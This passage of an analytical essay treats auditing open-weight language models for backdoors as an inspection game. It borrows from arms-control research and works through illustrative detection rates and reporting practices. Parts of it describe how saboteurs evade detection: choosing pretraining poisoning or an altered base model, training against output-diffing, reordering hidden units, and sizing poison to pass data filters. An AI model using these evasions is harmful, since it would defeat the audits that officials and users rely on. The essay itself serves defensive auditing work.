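No published test gives a usable value for α, but Petrowitsch and colleagues show how false alarms can arise. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, none of the methods ranked words describing the planted behavior highly in the control. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The weight-based methods pointed to refusal words in that control too, and did so as strongly as in the backdoored model when the researchers trained the backdoor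 as a small add-on. An auditor who looked only at the highly ranked words would have suspected a clean model. The researchers add that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales, with no backdoor, would probably look much like one with a backdoor about whales.

An auditor who demands stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more backdoors, and the developer can make this trade-off worse. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) describes the same problem for nuclear inspectors who must keep their false-positive rate below 5 percent. The inspected country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion. A developer could similarly make post-training long and varied, so that many harmless differences look odd. It wouldn't have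 to justify this, since developers already train this way.

### When the saboteur can choose the stage

The analysis so far has treated the saboteur's choice of stage as fixed, but a state that knows about the comparison can change its choice in response. Game theorists have studied such situations since the 1960s, originally for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation.

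Suppose a backdoor works 90 percent of the time if it is added in post-training, 40 percent if it is planted through pretraining text, and 80 percent if it is in an altered base model, which a cooperating developer could publish. The last column multiplies each success rate by the chance of escaping detection.

| Illustrative numbers | Backdoor works | Comparison detects it | Works and escapes detection |
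|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 90% | 70% | 27% |
| Pretraining text | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Altered base | 80% | 10% | 72% |

Without a comparison, the saboteur would choose post-training and succeed 90 percent of the time. If the only alternative is planting text in the pretraining data, the comparison makes that the better option, and the success rate falls to 36 percent. Out of 100 such attempts, 40 produce a working backdoor, and the comparison detects four of them. An auditor who sees only four detections might conclude that the comparison was useless, even though it had pushed the saboteur into a much worse option.

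If the saboteur can alter the base model, most of that gain disappears, because the saboteur's success rate falls only from 90 to 72 percent. Improving the comparison also barely helps the auditor. Once D_post exceeds 0.2, post-training is the worse choice for the saboteur, and raising D_post further changes nothing. If pretraining text is the only alternative, the threshold is 0.6.

The 40 percent is the least certain of these figures. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, success varied widely with the trigger even though the poison was certain to reach the corpus. An outsider's poison might not reach it, so their chance of success could be far lower.

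The suspicion an auditor should start with also depends on how saboteurs respond to the comparison. Suppose that 5 percent of models would hide a working backdoor if nobody compared them with their bases, and that every saboteur would then use post-training. If 90 percent of attempts succeed, saboteurs target about 5.6 percent of models. If they all switch to pretraining text, only 2.2 percent of models hide a working backdoor before the test, and a clean comparison lowers this to 2.0 percent. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the saboteurs' change of plan. If they all alter the base instead, the figure is 4.4 percent before the test and 4.0 percent after a clean result. For a ministry that suspects the developer, 4.0 percent is the more relevant estimate.

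Arms-control research supports the idea that violators and inspectors respond to each other's choices. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports that inspectors who divide their work among several areas should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, and that violations concentrate there too. Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016), in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, apply similar reasoning to a state that might seek nuclear weapons. They map every technically feasible route, then use game theory to choose the inspections. An auditor who tests only post-training has in effect inspected only one of the possible routes.

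### Deterring the attempt

A saboteur may also give up altogether. In Avenhaus's basic model, a state gains G from an undetected violation and loses L if inspectors detect it. Compliance gives it zero, so it complies when

chance of escaping detection < L / (L + G)

In the example, a backdoor added in post-training escapes detection 30 percent of the time. The state would refrain if the harm from being caught were more than about 0.43 times what it stood to gain. A backdoor in the base model escapes 90 percent of the time, so the harm would have to be more than nine times the gain to deter the state. The chance that insertion fails doesn't affect these thresholds, as long as a failed attempt does the state no harm and leaves nothing to detect.

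The loss may be small for a state, since a suspicious difference between two files doesn't show who planted the behavior or whether anyone meant to.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that might face a false accusation gains less from being honest. When Avenhaus includes this loss, the inspector has to detect more violations to make compliance worthwhile.

It also matters whether the auditor is committed to testing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a standard model in which inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. In equilibrium, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a violator. Harsher punishment leaves that rate unchanged and only makes inspections rarer. The model assumes that every inspection of a violator succeeds. *Inspection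 and crime prevention* (2013) allows inspections to fail, and with a detection rate D, the same reasoning gives

violation rate = cost / (D × reward)

If an inspection costs 5 percent of the reward, the violation rate is about 7 percent when D is 0.7 and 50 percent when D is 0.1.

An inspector does better if it can bind itself to a strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which studies a limited number of inspections spread over a longer period, finds that such an inspector can induce legal behavior for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus likewise finds that an inspector who always verifies, and credibly announces the false-alarm rate it will accept, can induce the state to comply. A ministry could apply this by announcing that it will test every open-weight model before buying it and by stating which kinds of findings would end a purchase.

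But announcing the methods could help a saboteur, who can train against a comparison if they know the auditor will run it. In Avenhaus's model, by contrast, knowing the inspector's strategy does not help the state hide a violation. Forethought suggests that companies may need to keep some audit details private if attackers gain a strong advantage by practicing against the audits. A ministry could publish the rule and the consequences while keeping its test prompts and choice of reference models secret.

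The developer of an open-weight model also can't change files that others have already downloaded. A ministry auditing the model can keep its copy and test it again whenever a better detection method appears, so a saboteur has to plan for methods that don't exist yet.

### How to report a clean comparison

"No backdoor found" is too broad a description of a clean result, because a reader will take it to cover every stage. A report could instead say something like this:

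The ministry compared the published chat model with the published base, using one method based on weights and one based on outputs. Ordinary post-training could plausibly explain every difference it found. In trials, these methods detected 70 percent of backdoors added in post-training and flagged 10 percent of clean models. The comparison was not designed to find behavior already present in the published base, and the ministry could not confirm that the chat model was trained from that base.

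The percentages are again illustrative, and a ministry that had not run such trials should say so. It should also give the detection and false-alarm rates separately from any final probability, so that officials who start from different suspicions can draw their own conclusions. With a detection rate of 52 percent and no false alarms, a clean result lowers an initial suspicion of 20 percent to 10.7 percent, and one of 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

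The report should name the kinds of method because they fail in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned a model to mention whales when it saw a trigger, then ranked about 72,500 words by how strongly each method pointed to them. Diff Mining, which compares outputs, and the best weight-based method both ranked a whale word first. When they trained the model to keep whale words improbable on ordinary prompts, Diff Mining's top whale word fell to 8,582nd place, while the weight-based method still ranked one first. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first after two other changes, but the weight-based method's top whale word fell to 101st place when they reordered the model's hidden units and to 261st when they trained only the parts of each layer that read the internal signal.

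They recommend using both kinds of method. They tested these evasions separately, however, and a saboteur could try to combine them.

A clean result from an afternoon's automated run also deserves less weight than one from a month of work, even if the methods were the same. *Diff Mining* mentions earlier auditing exercises in which some teams failed to find a model's hidden biases even after tens of researcher-hours.

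### Which check to add next

After a clean comparison, the most useful next check is one that doesn't depend on the published base. The next table continues the example without false alarms, adding a second check that is assumed to find half of the remaining backdoors of the kind it covers.

| Second check (illustrative) | Suspicion left, 70% share for post-training | Suspicion left, 30% share for post-training |
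|---|---|---|
| Another comparison with the same base | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| A check for backdoors already in the base | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| A check that works whatever the stage | 1.2% | 1.9% |

In the first case, another comparison with the same base is nearly as useful as checking the base, but in the second it is much less useful. It adds nothing against a saboteur who can alter the base, whereas checking the base would cut that saboteur's success rate from 72 to 36 percent.

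The easiest option is to repeat the output comparison with an unrelated reference model, but nobody has shown that this finds poison from pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining tests of a model's internals with an audit of its training data. They consider it easier for an auditor with access to the data to search for a particular behavior, such as insecure code, than to filter out every kind of poison. A filter would have to be extremely accurate. They calculate that if 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker could get past a filter that caught 99.9 percent of the poison by supplying 287 million poisoned tokens, less than 0.0003 percent of the corpus.

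Forethought expects that auditing only finished models will eventually not be enough. That is discouraging for a ministry that has only the weights. If it asked a developer under suspicion for data, the developer could leave some out.

For a model that will act as an agent, restricting what it can do probably adds more protection than any further test of the weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that the agent must eventually run a particular command, whatever the trigger was. The ministry can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures don't change the chance of a backdoor, but they reduce the harm it can do. They work the same way whether the behavior came from web text or the last day of fine-tuning. If they stopped 80 percent of harmful actions, the success rate for an altered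 base would fall from 72 to about 14 percent.

Approved lists work best against conspicuous actions such as downloading and running an unknown program. They wouldn't stop an agent from writing slightly flawed code. For that problem, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check one another's work, which is more promising as long as the reviewing model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data. Slanted advice is even harder to control, because the harm occurs when an official reads and believes it.
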